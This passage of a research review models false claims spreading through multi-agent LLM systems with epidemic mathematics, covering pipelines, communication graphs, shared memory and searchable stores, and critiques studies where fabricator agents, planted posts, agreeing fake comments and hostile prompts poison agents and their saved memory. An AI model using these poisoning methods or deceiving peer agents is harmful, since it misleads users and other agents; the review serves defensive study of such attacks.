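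Xie and colleagues also measured the effect of intervening late in a software workflow. They counted "polluted rounds", the amount of erroneous material the agents had produced before the intervention. The count was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They take this as evidence of consensus inertia, a growing resistance to correction.

However, the count was almost certain to rise, since erroneous text accumulates if agents keep writing after an error enters. The result shows that waiting to intervene leaves more to clean up. To show that agents resist correction more as time passes, the researchers would have had to correct them at each step and count how many dropped the claim.

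### A pipeline with a spectral radius of zero

A one-way pipeline has no loops, so its spectral radius ρ is 0 and no value of β satisfies the condition βρ > δ. This means only that a claim can't sustain itself by circulating; it can still spread down the pipeline. The chain in the codeword calibration is one such pipeline, with each agent linked only to the next. LangChain and MetaGPT also pass work only forwards, and the tracked error reached 89% and 100% of their agents, respectively.

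The threshold is a poor guide to reach, as a small change to the graph shows. Xie and colleagues also tested chains in which each pair of neighbours had a 30% chance of a backward link. One such link raises ρ from 0 to 1. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the reproduction number would rise from 0 to 25, but a single extra link can't bring the claim to any agent that wasn't already downstream.

For a pipeline that runs once, the useful quantity is the probability that the claim survives every hand-off. If each agent reads only its predecessor's work and adopts the claim with probability β, the claim survives L hand-offs with probability

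β × β × … × β = β^L

The average number of adopters, counting the first agent, is 1 + β + β² + … + β^L, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − β). At LangChain's fitted value of 0.985, the claim has a 96% chance of surviving three hand-offs, an 86% chance of surviving ten and a 47% chance of surviving fifty. In an endless chain it would eventually die out, but only after reaching about 67 agents on average, far more than a real pipeline contains.

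The result for three hand-offs matches the LangChain experiment, where 96% of runs ended with the claim in the final output. For MetaGPT, with β = 0.593, the formula gives 21%, against 94% in the experiment. MetaGPT's later agents read all the earlier documents, so the last of four agents may see the claim three times. Allowing for these extra exposures raises the prediction to 84%. An agent that leaves out a false claim therefore does little to stop it if the next agent can read the original.

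The formula also assumes that each agent gets only one chance to pass the claim on. If the same agents interact over repeated rounds and never drop the claim, as the fitted equation nearly implies, a failed attempt only delays the claim. It then takes 1/β rounds on average to cross each link and eventually reaches the end of the chain.

In the debates of Becker and colleagues, 10% to 32% of disagreeing agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer. A pipeline with those adoption rates would be much safer, since even at 32% a false claim would survive three hand-offs only 3% of the time. But agents in a debate have already answered the question themselves, while an agent in a pipeline often has only its predecessor's work to go on.

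### Chains that remove errors

Some chains reduce errors. In the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked the mistakes that models made on their own, without planting any. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content. To do this, they split the answer into claims, compared the claims with reference facts and asked a language model to judge them.

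The average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over three agents. By comparison, a single agent working alone was 79.2% accurate, and an agent that could retrieve documents was 81.5% accurate.

Not all of the fall in the score comes from correction. The averages for each model exactly match those for each position, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The improvement along the chain could simply mean that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3.

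A second experiment varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two explanations. The final score was 0.33 or 0.34 when GPT-5.3 went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first. This difference is more than half of the original drop, so reading earlier answers seems to help. The best order still ended with LLaMA, with a final score of 0.26.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what happened to them. Over both hand-offs, agents corrected 35% of claims, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In 4% of cases they spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim, which helps explain how accuracy could fall along with the score.

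These figures give a rough survival rate for ordinary mistakes. Counting only unchanged and worsened claims, 34% survived the first hand-off and 24% the second, so about 8% would survive both. Counting weakened and reworded ones too, about a quarter would. By the same calculation, LangChain's fitted value gives 97%. (The estimate leaves out claims that the second agent dropped and the third picked up again from the first answer.)

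The most likely reason for the difference is that all three models learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent can recognise a mistake about it, but no model could know from training whether a fictional project had moved its data. A chain may therefore be good at removing errors about common knowledge but poor at removing those about new products, private files or the results of earlier steps.

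### More paths through a one-way graph

A group can be dense and still have no loops. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* arranges six agents in a fixed order and varies how many earlier agents each one reads. In the chain, each agent reads only its predecessor. In what the paper calls the full graph, each agent reads every agent before it. Both graphs have a spectral radius of 0 because neither has loops.

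Suppose, under the simple model, that an agent adopts a claim with probability one half for each earlier adopter it reads. A claim that starts with the first agent reaches the last one 3% of the time in the chain and 88% of the time in the full graph. The full graph's extra links create sixteen routes from the first agent to the last, compared with one in the chain.

In the experiment, six copies of GPT-3.5 with different roles answered questions from MMLU. Shen, Liu and colleagues took 500 questions the group had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer, to see whether the group's answer changed. They then took 500 questions the group had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. They divided each agent's result by the square root of the agent's number of links, then averaged over agents, so that well-connected agents would not dominate.

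The score for spreading errors was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full graph, and the score for spreading right answers was 10.5% higher in the full graph than in the chain. Both numbers understate the effect of density, because the division shrinks scores most where there are many links. A changed answer counts for 0.45 in the full graph and about 0.80 on average in the chain. If the percentages are relative and changes were equally common at every position, the full graph roughly doubled how often a single wrong agent misled the group and how often a single right agent corrected it.

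This explains why a moderate number of links can work best. Agents need enough links for good answers to spread, but with very many, one mistake can replace the other agents' answers. The best number depends on whether an agent that disagrees with the group is more often right or wrong, so it should vary with the task and the model.

The gain in accuracy was small in a later comparison using GPT-4o. On MMLU, random graphs scored 84.3%, chains 83.0% and complete graphs 82.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, chains did best of the three at 88.3%, while complete graphs scored 80.1%, below the 82.3% of a single agent.

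Despite the finding that chains resist errors, another test in the same paper found them vulnerable to an attack on a single agent. When the researchers attacked one agent with a hostile prompt, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in chains and trees, which they identify as the fragile structures. An error has few routes to spread along in a chain, but an attacked agent may be the only route by which earlier work reaches the end, so it can spoil everything that passes through it. In a denser graph, later agents can still read the other agents' work.

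### Estimating a reproduction number for six agents

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared graphs in which claims can circulate. Six agents, running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 500 from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They exchanged answers for five rounds on a ring, a complete graph, or a scale-free graph, where a few hubs have most of the links.

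Some runs had one agent inserting false claims, some had two agents doing so together, and some had a claim-checking program biased towards accepting false claims. The defence gave less weight to agents with a record of false claims, checked claims against outside evidence, and shut out the worst agents.

For the six-agent system overall, the paper reports a reproduction number of 1.08 without the defence and 0.81 with it. The table shows the results for each graph under attack. Growth is the share of false claims in the last round divided by the share in the first.

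| Graph | Defence | Reproduction number | False claims | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | No | 0.86 | 9.1% | 1.18 |
| Ring | Yes | 0.61 | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Complete | No | 1.13 | 12.6% | 1.37 |
| Complete | Yes | 0.81 | 7.3% | 1.01 |
| Scale-free | No | 1.21 | 13.9% | 1.45 |
| Scale-free | Yes | 0.92 | 8.6% | 1.12 |

The ranking is plausible, since the ring has the fewest links and the scale-free graph has hubs. The reproduction numbers are harder to trust, because Jamshidi calculated them from a formula for adoption probabilities instead of counting the adoptions each adopter caused. For every pair of agents, the formula gives a probability Pij that agent i adopts a claim from agent j. This probability rises with j's confidence and j's structural influence on i, and falls as their answers diverge. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents.

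This average ignores how the links are arranged, so it can understate the danger of hubs. A star with one hub and five leaves has ten one-way links. If each link has a probability of 0.5, the average is 10 × 0.5/6, or 0.83, which suggests that the claim dies out. But the spectral radius of the same probabilities is 0.5 × √5, or 1.12, which is above the threshold. The paper also defines the spectral radius and calls it the formal test of stability.

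The algorithm uses Pij to determine whether agent j's answer enters agent i's input. In this report's terms, Pij is a probability of exposure, not of adoption.

Several of the reported values also don't make sense for a reproduction number. The paper gives 0.34 for a single agent, which has no other agent to pass a claim to. For groups without an attack, it gives 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The number rises from 0.78 when agents exchange answers for one round to 1.32 for ten rounds, although a reproduction number should not depend on how long the experiment runs. On the undefended ring, false claims grew by 18% with a reproduction number below 1. New errors and continuing attacks could cause such growth, but in that case a value below 1 doesn't show that falsehoods are declining.

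The directly measured shares of false claims are better evidence. They rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, and the defence lowered them on every graph. Outside checking was the most effective single measure, reducing the overall share from 11.8% to 8.9%, and all three measures together reduced it to 7.2%. Without an attack, false claims made up less than 2% of claims, and in one set of runs their share fell slightly over the rounds. So these groups amplified false claims that an attacker kept pushing, but showed little sign of amplifying their own mistakes.

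### Why the studies disagree about density

Errors spread more in denser networks in the experiments of Shen, Liu and colleagues and of Jamshidi, and among the grok-4.3 agents, whose choices followed reliability labels. But density made almost no difference to the final result among the six frameworks, because chains, stars and complete graphs all ended at or near full adoption.

The framework runs could hardly have shown a difference in the final share of agents that believe a claim. If agents adopt a claim readily and almost never drop it, it eventually spreads to every agent in any network where it can reach them all, and density affects only how fast this happens. To see an effect on the final share, a researcher needs claims that agents sometimes reject, or runs that stop before the claim has reached everyone.

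The studies also measured different outcomes. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted a single error, and no agent had contrary evidence to send, so extra links could only do harm. Shen, Liu and colleagues scored the group's final answer to questions that some agents could answer correctly, so extra links could also help. Both results can hold for the same team, since a dense group may be a better choice for answering a general-knowledge question but a worse one for passing on a project's deadline, which the other agents cannot check.

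## Shared memory and searchable pages as a lasting source of exposure

A false record in a shared store can mislead agents that have no link to its author, even after the author has stopped running. Similarly, a contaminated well can infect strangers weeks after the person who contaminated it has recovered. Cholera spreads both through water and by direct contact between people, and *Reframing Optimal Control Problems for Infectious Disease Management in Low-Income Countries* notes that the bacterium can stay viable in water for months to over a year.

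### A model with a store

In *Multiple Transmission Pathways and Disease Dynamics in a Waterborne Pathogen Model*, Tien and Earn (2010) add a water compartment to the SIR model. Infected people shed a pathogen into the water, where it decays, and susceptible people catch the disease from the water or from infected people. The model below adapts theirs to agents and false records, which they did not study, and leaves out births and deaths.

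Write s for the fraction of agents that are susceptible, i for the fraction that have adopted the claim, and w for the number of false records in the store per agent. Then

ds/dt = −b1si − b2sw

di/dt = b1si + b2sw − gi

dw/dt = xi − dw

Agents adopt the claim from peers at rate b1 and from the store at rate b2. Adopters write records at rate x and recover at rate g, and records decay at rate d. (In the rumor models, d was the rate at which spreaders stop by themselves. Here it applies only to records.)

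Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, explains the reproduction number of a waterborne disease by following one infected person, and the same approach works here. An adopter keeps the claim for 1/g days on average. In that time it converts b1/g agents by message and writes x/g records. Each record stays in the store for 1/d days and, while the claim is rare, converts b2 agents a day. The store therefore adds (x/g) × (1/d) × b2 adoptions, and

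R0 = b1/g + b2x/(gd)

Suppose b1 = b2 = 0.1, g = 0.2 and x = 0.5. An adopter then keeps the claim for five days on average, converts half an agent by message and writes 2.5 records. If records last one day (d = 1), they convert another quarter of an agent, so R0 = 0.75 and the claim dies out. If records last ten days (d = 0.1), they convert 2.5 agents and R0 rises to 3.0, although the agents are no more gullible and message one another no more often. R0 reaches the threshold of 1 when records last two days (d = 0.5).

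Tien and Earn prove that the final-size equation of the SIR model still holds when transmission through water is added. With R0 = 3, about 94% of agents would eventually adopt the claim if recovery were permanent. If agents became susceptible again on recovering, the share holding the claim would settle at two thirds.

As d approaches 0, R0 grows without limit, even if agents never persuade one another directly, as long as adopters write records and some readers believe them. In a store that never loses records, every such claim is above the threshold, and each agent that keeps searching will eventually adopt it. Low values of d may well be common. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on accumulating and retrieving records than on correcting them or giving them up.

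Longer-lasting records speed up the spread only to a limit. Tien and Earn's formula for early growth gives the claim in the example a doubling time of 5.6 days when records last ten days and 3.9 days when they last forever. A claim with the same R0 of 3 that spread only by message would double every 1.7 days, because there would be no delay while readers found old records.

Judging a claim by its early growth can therefore lead a developer to underestimate the danger of a store. If a claim doubled every 5.6 days and the developer knew that agents keep it for five days but ignored the store, they would estimate R0 at 1.6 instead of 3.0. Tien and Earn show two outbreak curves that nearly overlap, although R0 is 4.5 in the model without water and 9.3 in the model with it.

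A person who plants a claim can also add articles to the store before any agent adopts the claim. With the numbers above and d = 1, eleven planted articles would directly convert 1.1 agents, and further spread would raise the total to about four. With d = 0.1, the same articles would convert eleven agents even if no agent passed the claim on.

### What ranked search changes

In this model, doubling the number of records doubles the rate at which readers adopt the claim. *Modelling cholera in periodic environments* notes that Tien and Earn's model has no saturation, the level beyond which more pathogen makes no difference. That assumption fits search engines poorly because an agent usually reads only the first few results.

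Suppose a search returns three results. If nobody else has written about the topic, the first false record reaches every agent that looks up the topic, so it does far more damage than it would in the model. Once three false records fill the results, a fourth can only replace one of them. An agent that looks up the topic every ten days cannot adopt the claim from the store more than once in ten days, however many copies the store holds.

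Ranking can also make a false record harmless without removing it. A false page converts no agents if three accurate pages always rank above it. The rate d should therefore measure how quickly agents stop finding a record, which may happen long before anyone deletes it.

Deleting one of thirty copies of a false claim changes little if another takes its place in the search results, so a slow clean-up may show no benefit until only a few copies remain.

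### An experiment with 540 invented claims

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a large test of how false claims spread through messages, private memory and a searchable web together. They used 540 false claims, each placing an invented thing in some category, across eight domains and four levels of plausibility. A highly plausible claim says that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. An implausible one describes a working electronic computer from a layer of earth 20,000 years old, and an impossible one concerns the largest prime number. The simulated web began with 1,618 background pages, none of which mentioned the invented things.

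Each trial had one fabricator and five honest agents, all running on the same model. The fabricator first sent a message and published an article supporting the claim. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched the web using the claim as the query. Each agent then read the top three results, its neighbours' messages and its own notes, and accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. The fabricator and every honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article each round.

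The table shows the percentage of honest agents that accepted the claims both when asked directly with no other information and at the end of the ten rounds.

| Model | Asked directly | Complete graph | Tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
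| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 |

Acceptance rose from 0–9.1% to 33.7–96.0%. The starting figures were low partly because Yu and colleagues had dropped claims that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence. The final figures are still striking, since only the fabricator and the agents it had persuaded supported each claim.

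The agents in a group usually either all accepted a claim or all rejected it. With Qwen3-8B in the complete graph, there were five honest agents, and all five accepted the same claim in 82% of cases. If each had independently accepted claims with a probability of 84.4%, all five would have done so in only 43% of cases. They may not have persuaded one another, since all five ran on the same model and could read the same three results.

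The table also makes models that write convincing articles look more gullible, because the fabricator ran on the same model as its victims. Yu and colleagues ran a separate test with Qwen3-8B as the fabricator and a sample of 100 claims. In the complete graph, acceptance by Claude Opus 5 agents fell from 47.2% in the main experiment to 10.0%, and acceptance by GPT-5.5 agents fell from 52.3% to 30.6%. Acceptance by Llama-3.1-8B agents rose from 64.7% to 81.2%, perhaps because Qwen3-8B wrote more persuasively than Llama-3.1-8B.

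Agents accepted less plausible claims slightly less often. Averaged over the four Qwen models and the three graphs, acceptance fell from 97.8% for highly plausible claims to 82.4% for impossible ones. Qwen models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics. In one trial, a Gemini agent rejected a claim that there is a largest prime by citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many. Claims about invented products, such as a new wristband, can't be disproved this way, which may be why agents accepted them so often.

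Accepting a claim also affected what agents recommended. After the discussion, Yu and colleagues asked agents to name three items from the relevant category, for the 260 claims where this made sense. Agents included the invented item in 13% to 76% of answers, depending on the model and on whether they searched again. When they included it, they usually put it first. Some agents therefore relied on the claim, in the sense used earlier, as well as asserting it.

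### The communication graph and speed

The shape of the communication graph made little difference to how many agents eventually accepted a claim. For nine of the ten models, acceptance rates in the three graphs were within five percentage points of one another. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, with 47.2% acceptance in the complete graph and 33.7% in the two-community graph. The graph's shape probably mattered little for most models because all agents searched the same web, so an agent far from the fabricator could find its article in the first round. Cutting links between agents does little to limit the spread of a false claim if they can still read the same false page.

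Adding more fabricators also raised acceptance only slightly. With five honest agents, acceptance for Qwen3-8B rose from 84.4% with one fabricator to 88.5% with five. In a group of nine, a single fabricator still persuaded 83.4% of honest agents.

Yu and colleagues report that the graph affected how quickly agents agreed. They measured the last round, starting from round 2, in which any honest agent switched to accepting a claim. For the Qwen models, this was round 3.7 on average with two communities and round 5.1 in the complete graph. They suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delay agreement.

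But this average excludes an agent that accepts the claim in round 1 and never wavers, and it counts one that accepts, hesitates and accepts again as late. It therefore measures when opinions settle, so a claim could reach most agents sooner in the complete graph and still score as slower there.

### After the fabricator leaves

In a test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues also withdrew the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. At every level of plausibility, acceptance in round 10 was within 0.8 percentage points of acceptance in round 5. Keeping the fabricator active instead added at most 2.6 points. Acceptance fell substantially only when the researchers added corrections.

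The claims did not need continued promotion over these five rounds. But nothing in the simulated web expired, so d was zero. By the end of round 5, the web could hold thirty articles supporting a claim, while the search results had room for only three. Each agent also kept its own notes from earlier rounds. A claim therefore had almost no way to fade, and the result can't show how long it would last in a store whose records age or drop down the rankings.

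### Does write-back sustain the claim?

Yu and colleagues suggest that write-back creates a feedback loop that can sustain a false claim, because persuaded agents write articles that persuade others. Two of their additional tests bear on this explanation, both using Qwen3-8B in the complete graph with the fabricator active throughout.

In the first test, they switched off the agents' sources of information in different combinations.

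| Sources available to honest agents | Accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Messages, memory and web search | 84.4% |
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Web search and messages | 88.2% |
| Web search and memory | 86.0% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 6.6% |

Web search accounted for most of the claims' acceptance. Agents that could only search accepted as many claims as agents with all three sources, and acceptance never exceeded 30% without search. This is consistent with the store acting as a reservoir, at least when the fabricator keeps adding to it.

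The second test changed who could publish. When honest agents published nothing, acceptance was 83.1%, 1.3 points lower than in the main experiment, so articles by persuaded agents contributed almost nothing to the claim's final reach. When honest agents could publish whether they accepted or rejected the claim, acceptance was 80.4%.

A third result suggests why. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B ten search results once, with no discussion or earlier rounds. If one of the ten supported the false claim, the model accepted the claim 88.1% of the time, and if five or more did, it accepted the claim at least 98.0% of the time. One article was enough for most claims, so further copies could add little.

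The tests therefore support the idea that a searchable store spreads false claims, but not the idea that victims' own articles sustain those claims. To test the second idea, the researchers would have had to switch off write-back and withdraw the fabricator in the same trial. Even then, the five articles the fabricator had published by round 5 could have filled all three search results on their own.

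Write-back may matter more for cautious models. In one trial, an agent running on GPT-5.5 found the fabricator's article about the Smart Band Rowan and answered "uncertain" because no independent source confirmed the claim. One round later, its search returned three articles about the band, one by the fabricator and two by honest agents that had accepted the claim. As the feedback-loop explanation predicts, the agent then accepted it too and published a fourth article.

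An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved similarly with a claim about a secret Amazon division called Project Bindweed. It asked for corroboration in the first round, then found a second article and wrote that "two independent sources" now confirmed the division. (The fabricator could have written both, since it published one every round.)

Qwen3-8B seldom needed a second source, so it was a poor choice for testing whether second sources matter. A better test would use GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, let the fabricator publish one article and leave, and delete that article after the first round. If the claim survived only when honest agents could publish, write-back would be the cause.

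### Memory that fills in the background

Only one agent reads a private memory, but false claims from shared sources can still collect there without the user noticing. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal assistants that stay active between conversations. A timer called the heartbeat regularly wakes the assistant to check sources such as email, news feeds and social sites. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks run in the same session as the assistant's conversation with the user. The assistant can read a false post during a check, save it to its notes and repeat it days later as fact. The user never sees the post, and the notes may not include the claim's source.

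Zhang and colleagues tested this on a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The five assistants in the test ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had different personalities. The false posts recommended a software version with a known security flaw, promoted the riskier of two fictional financial products, or cited an academic paper that did not exist. None contained hidden instructions.

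When a moderator appeared to have written the post and every comment agreed with it, the assistant with a bold personality followed the post in 61% of tasks later in the same session, compared with 17% for the sceptical assistant. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's status. An attacker who can't become a moderator could therefore still influence assistants by opening several accounts to post agreeing comments.

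The researchers then tested whether the claim carried over to a new session. Before the first session ended, the user prompted the assistant to save what it had learned, with anything from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the whole session. The assistant had either read only the false post or browsed a feed in which one post in twenty was false. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the assistant saved the claim and the percentage in which it later acted on the claim, without access to web search.

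| Request to save | Saved, false post only | Acted on it later | Saved, one post in twenty false | Acted on it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 27 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Polite request | 40 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| Direct instruction | 64 | 42 | 13 | 7 |
| Request to review the session | 91 | 76 | 29 | 18 |

The headline figures of 91% and 76% come from the strongest request and from an assistant directed to a single false post. With a polite request and an ordinary feed, the assistant acted on the claim in 11% of runs, and without any request it never did. Web search lowered the 76% to 42% but did not reliably protect assistants in the same-session test, where the bold assistant followed bad financial advice more often with search access than without it.

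One false post in twenty misled these assistants far less often than one false result in ten misled Qwen3-8B. The models differed, but so did the tasks. Qwen3-8B had just asked about the claim, while the assistants were browsing a feed with no particular question and had to notice the false post among the others and find it worth saving.

In the store model, a saved note lowers the recovery rate g, because the agent keeps the claim after its session ends. The agent then has more time to write the claim into shared stores, which also raises their contribution to R0. Zhang and colleagues did not test this second effect, because their assistants answered a user and no other agent read the answers. Their results also come from a single model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Developers later proposed a fix that removes uneventful background checks from the session record but leaves the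 shared session in place.

### Evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). The published studies of Moltbook mostly measure things other than the spread of false claims, though it would seem an ideal place to observe that spread among agents outside the laboratory.

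In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 47,379 agents. They conclude that what an agent writes depends mainly on its current input, and that individual agents keep no lasting social memory. The platform still changes over time because agents respond to and reuse one another's posts.

A shared store matters most when agents forget quickly and posts last. If agents dropped a claim after one day (g = 1) but posts stayed findable for a hundred days (d = 0.01), and the other numbers from the earlier example stayed the same, messages would contribute 0.1 to R0 and the store would contribute 5. Most Moltbook posts, however, probably stay visible for far less than a hundred days. Agents wrote 44,566 posts on the busiest day in the data, so newer posts soon push each one out of view unless votes or a search bring it back.

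Other findings suggest that agents on Moltbook don't influence one another much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents' posts hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. It also found that the community had no shared memory of its influential figures and that agents tended to invent references to them. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study by Williams and Ferdinand in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day, but they mostly broadcast and seldom replied to one another in turn.

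These results do not rule out the spread of false claims. Li and colleagues compared the overall meaning of posts, which could stay the same even if an agent picked up a false figure for a battery's life. Claims can also spread when agents broadcast without conversing, since other agents only need to read them. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, did find influence within single threads, where hostile early posts made later replies more hostile. That fits Dube and colleagues' view that agents react to whatever is in front of them, though hostility is a tone rather than a claim that an agent can check.

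People or agents are trying to exploit Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity and two dedicated spam campaigns. In Dube and colleagues' data, 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments, so a few accounts could supply much of what the others read. But attempts to deceive don't show that other agents adopted the false claims, and Moltbook checks accounts so loosely that *Let There Be Claws* draws no conclusions about what its users believe or where their posts come from.

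None of these studies follows one false claim from agent to agent. Public posts show when an agent repeated a claim but not what it had read beforehand. If two agents make the same false statement, one may have copied the other, or both may have found it on the same outside page or received it from their owners. Planting a claim would solve part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues built their private copy of the site because planting claims on the live one would have exposed real agents to manipulated posts, and because other activity there would have made the cause of any change hard to identify.

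## Why a store that agents write to can end up mostly true or mostly false

When an agent saves its answers to the store it reads from, each saved answer affects what it reads next, and the store can drift towards the truth or away from it. The direction depends on how readily the agent repeats a false record it finds among true ones.

### The 1/k threshold

In a simple model, a store holds n records about one question, such as how long a battery lasts. A fraction f of them, the false share, contain the same false claim. At each step the agent retrieves k records at random, answers the question and adds its answer to the store. Records are never deleted.

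The copy function C(j) is the agent's probability of asserting the false claim when j of the k retrieved records assert it. We assume that C(0) = 0, so the agent never invents the claim.

If the new record is false with probability f, the false share stays the same on average, so the share grows only if that probability is higher than f. While false records are rare, a retrieval contains one of them with probability about kf and hardly ever contains two. The new record is then false with probability about kf × C(1), and the average change in the false share is

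(kf × C(1) − f)/(n + 1) = f(kC(1) − 1)/(n + 1)

The share therefore grows if C(1) is larger than 1/k. For k = 8 the threshold is 12.5%, so the share grows if an agent repeats a lone false record among seven true ones one time in five, but not if it does so one time in ten.

The product R = kC(1) acts as the store's reproduction number. In a store of fixed size n, where each new record replaces a random old one, a false record lasts n steps on average and has a k/n chance of being retrieved at each step. The agent therefore reads it k times on average and writes kC(1) new false records because of it. In a store that never deletes, false records remain, but new true records dilute them. The number of false records is then proportional to n^R, and their share to n^(R − 1).

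Suppose a store starts with ten records, one of them false, and grows to 160. If C(1) = 0.05, then R = 0.4. The number of false records grows to about three, but their share falls from 10% to 1.9%. If C(1) = 0.2, then R = 1.6, and the false share doubles by the time the store holds 32 records and doubles again by about 100. The second doubling takes more new records because each one is a smaller part of a larger store.

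### Two kinds of outcome

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with language models in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented companies and figures so that no model could know the answers from training, and made each false figure differ from the true one by a single digit. In the main test, the store began with one true record and nine false ones. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered an ordinary question about the company and saved the answer. A run counted as captured if more than half of the records were false at the end.

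In the first 15 runs, five models each worked on three topics. Eight runs ended with at most 31% false records and seven with at least 51%. A second test of 220 runs used 44 new topics. Of these runs, 39 ended at or below 31%, 173 at or above 51%, and only eight in between. The low group averaged 16% false records and the high group 95%.

Across all 220 runs, the store ended up 79% false on average, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure, so a developer who reports the average would be describing a rare outcome. The median was 98%, and 68% of runs ended within ten points of it.

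The captured share rose from 47% in the first test to 79% in the second, so the first three topics were not typical. All five models worked on the same topics, so the 15 runs are much weaker evidence than runs on 15 separate topics would be.

Chen and colleagues expected larger commercial models to be captured less than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Capture can result from sound reasoning, because if nine records out of ten agree and the agent has no other information, the majority's figure is the sensible answer. It is therefore more surprising that so many stores recovered.

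### Why the stores split

The table shows how often (in percent) each model asserted a false figure in the 220 runs, depending on how many of the eight retrieved records were false.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 93 | 100 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 | 13 | 23 | 27 | 40 | 59 | 86 | 100 |
| Ministral 8B | 3 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 33 | 71 | 86 | 100 |
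| Phi-4 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 52 | 91 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 31 | 42 | 54 | 68 | 88 | 90 | 100 |

(Qwen3-8B's first figure rests on only two retrievals, because its stores were almost never that clean.)

All five models are below 12.5% in the first column, so a rare false claim should fade. By the same reasoning, a rare truth in a mostly false store has a reproduction number of k(1 − C(k − 1)), because 1 − C(k − 1) is the chance that the agent sides with one true record against k − 1 false ones. For Gemma this is 8 × 0.07, or 0.56, so a rare truth fades as well, and a store that starts with a more even mix will tend to become mostly true or mostly false. The number is also below 1 for Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. For Granite and Ministral it is 1.1, but at that rate the true share would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 over the whole run.

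Chen and colleagues regard the split as unexplained, partly because their formula for the average drift predicts that four of the five models will move towards the truth from a store that is 90% false. That formula allows for retrievals with two or three true records, but their store started with only one. This matters for Gemma, which gave the false figure 93% of the time with one true record among those retrieved and 10% with two.

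A simulation of the loop that replaced each model with its measured copy function produced capture rates within nine percentage points of the real ones for all five models. With copy functions measured on only the first three topics, the simulation gave a capture rate of 9% for Gemma, when the actual rate was 68%. A developer would therefore need to measure the copy function on many topics before relying on it.

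Averaging a copy function over many topics hides large differences between them. In two of Gemma's runs, the first retrieval contained seven false records and one true one. In one run, Gemma wrote the true figure after that retrieval and in 148 of the 150 steps overall, and the store ended up 7% false. In the other, it wrote a false figure at every step, and the store ended up 99% false. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the store's composition, but the two runs were about different companies and figures.

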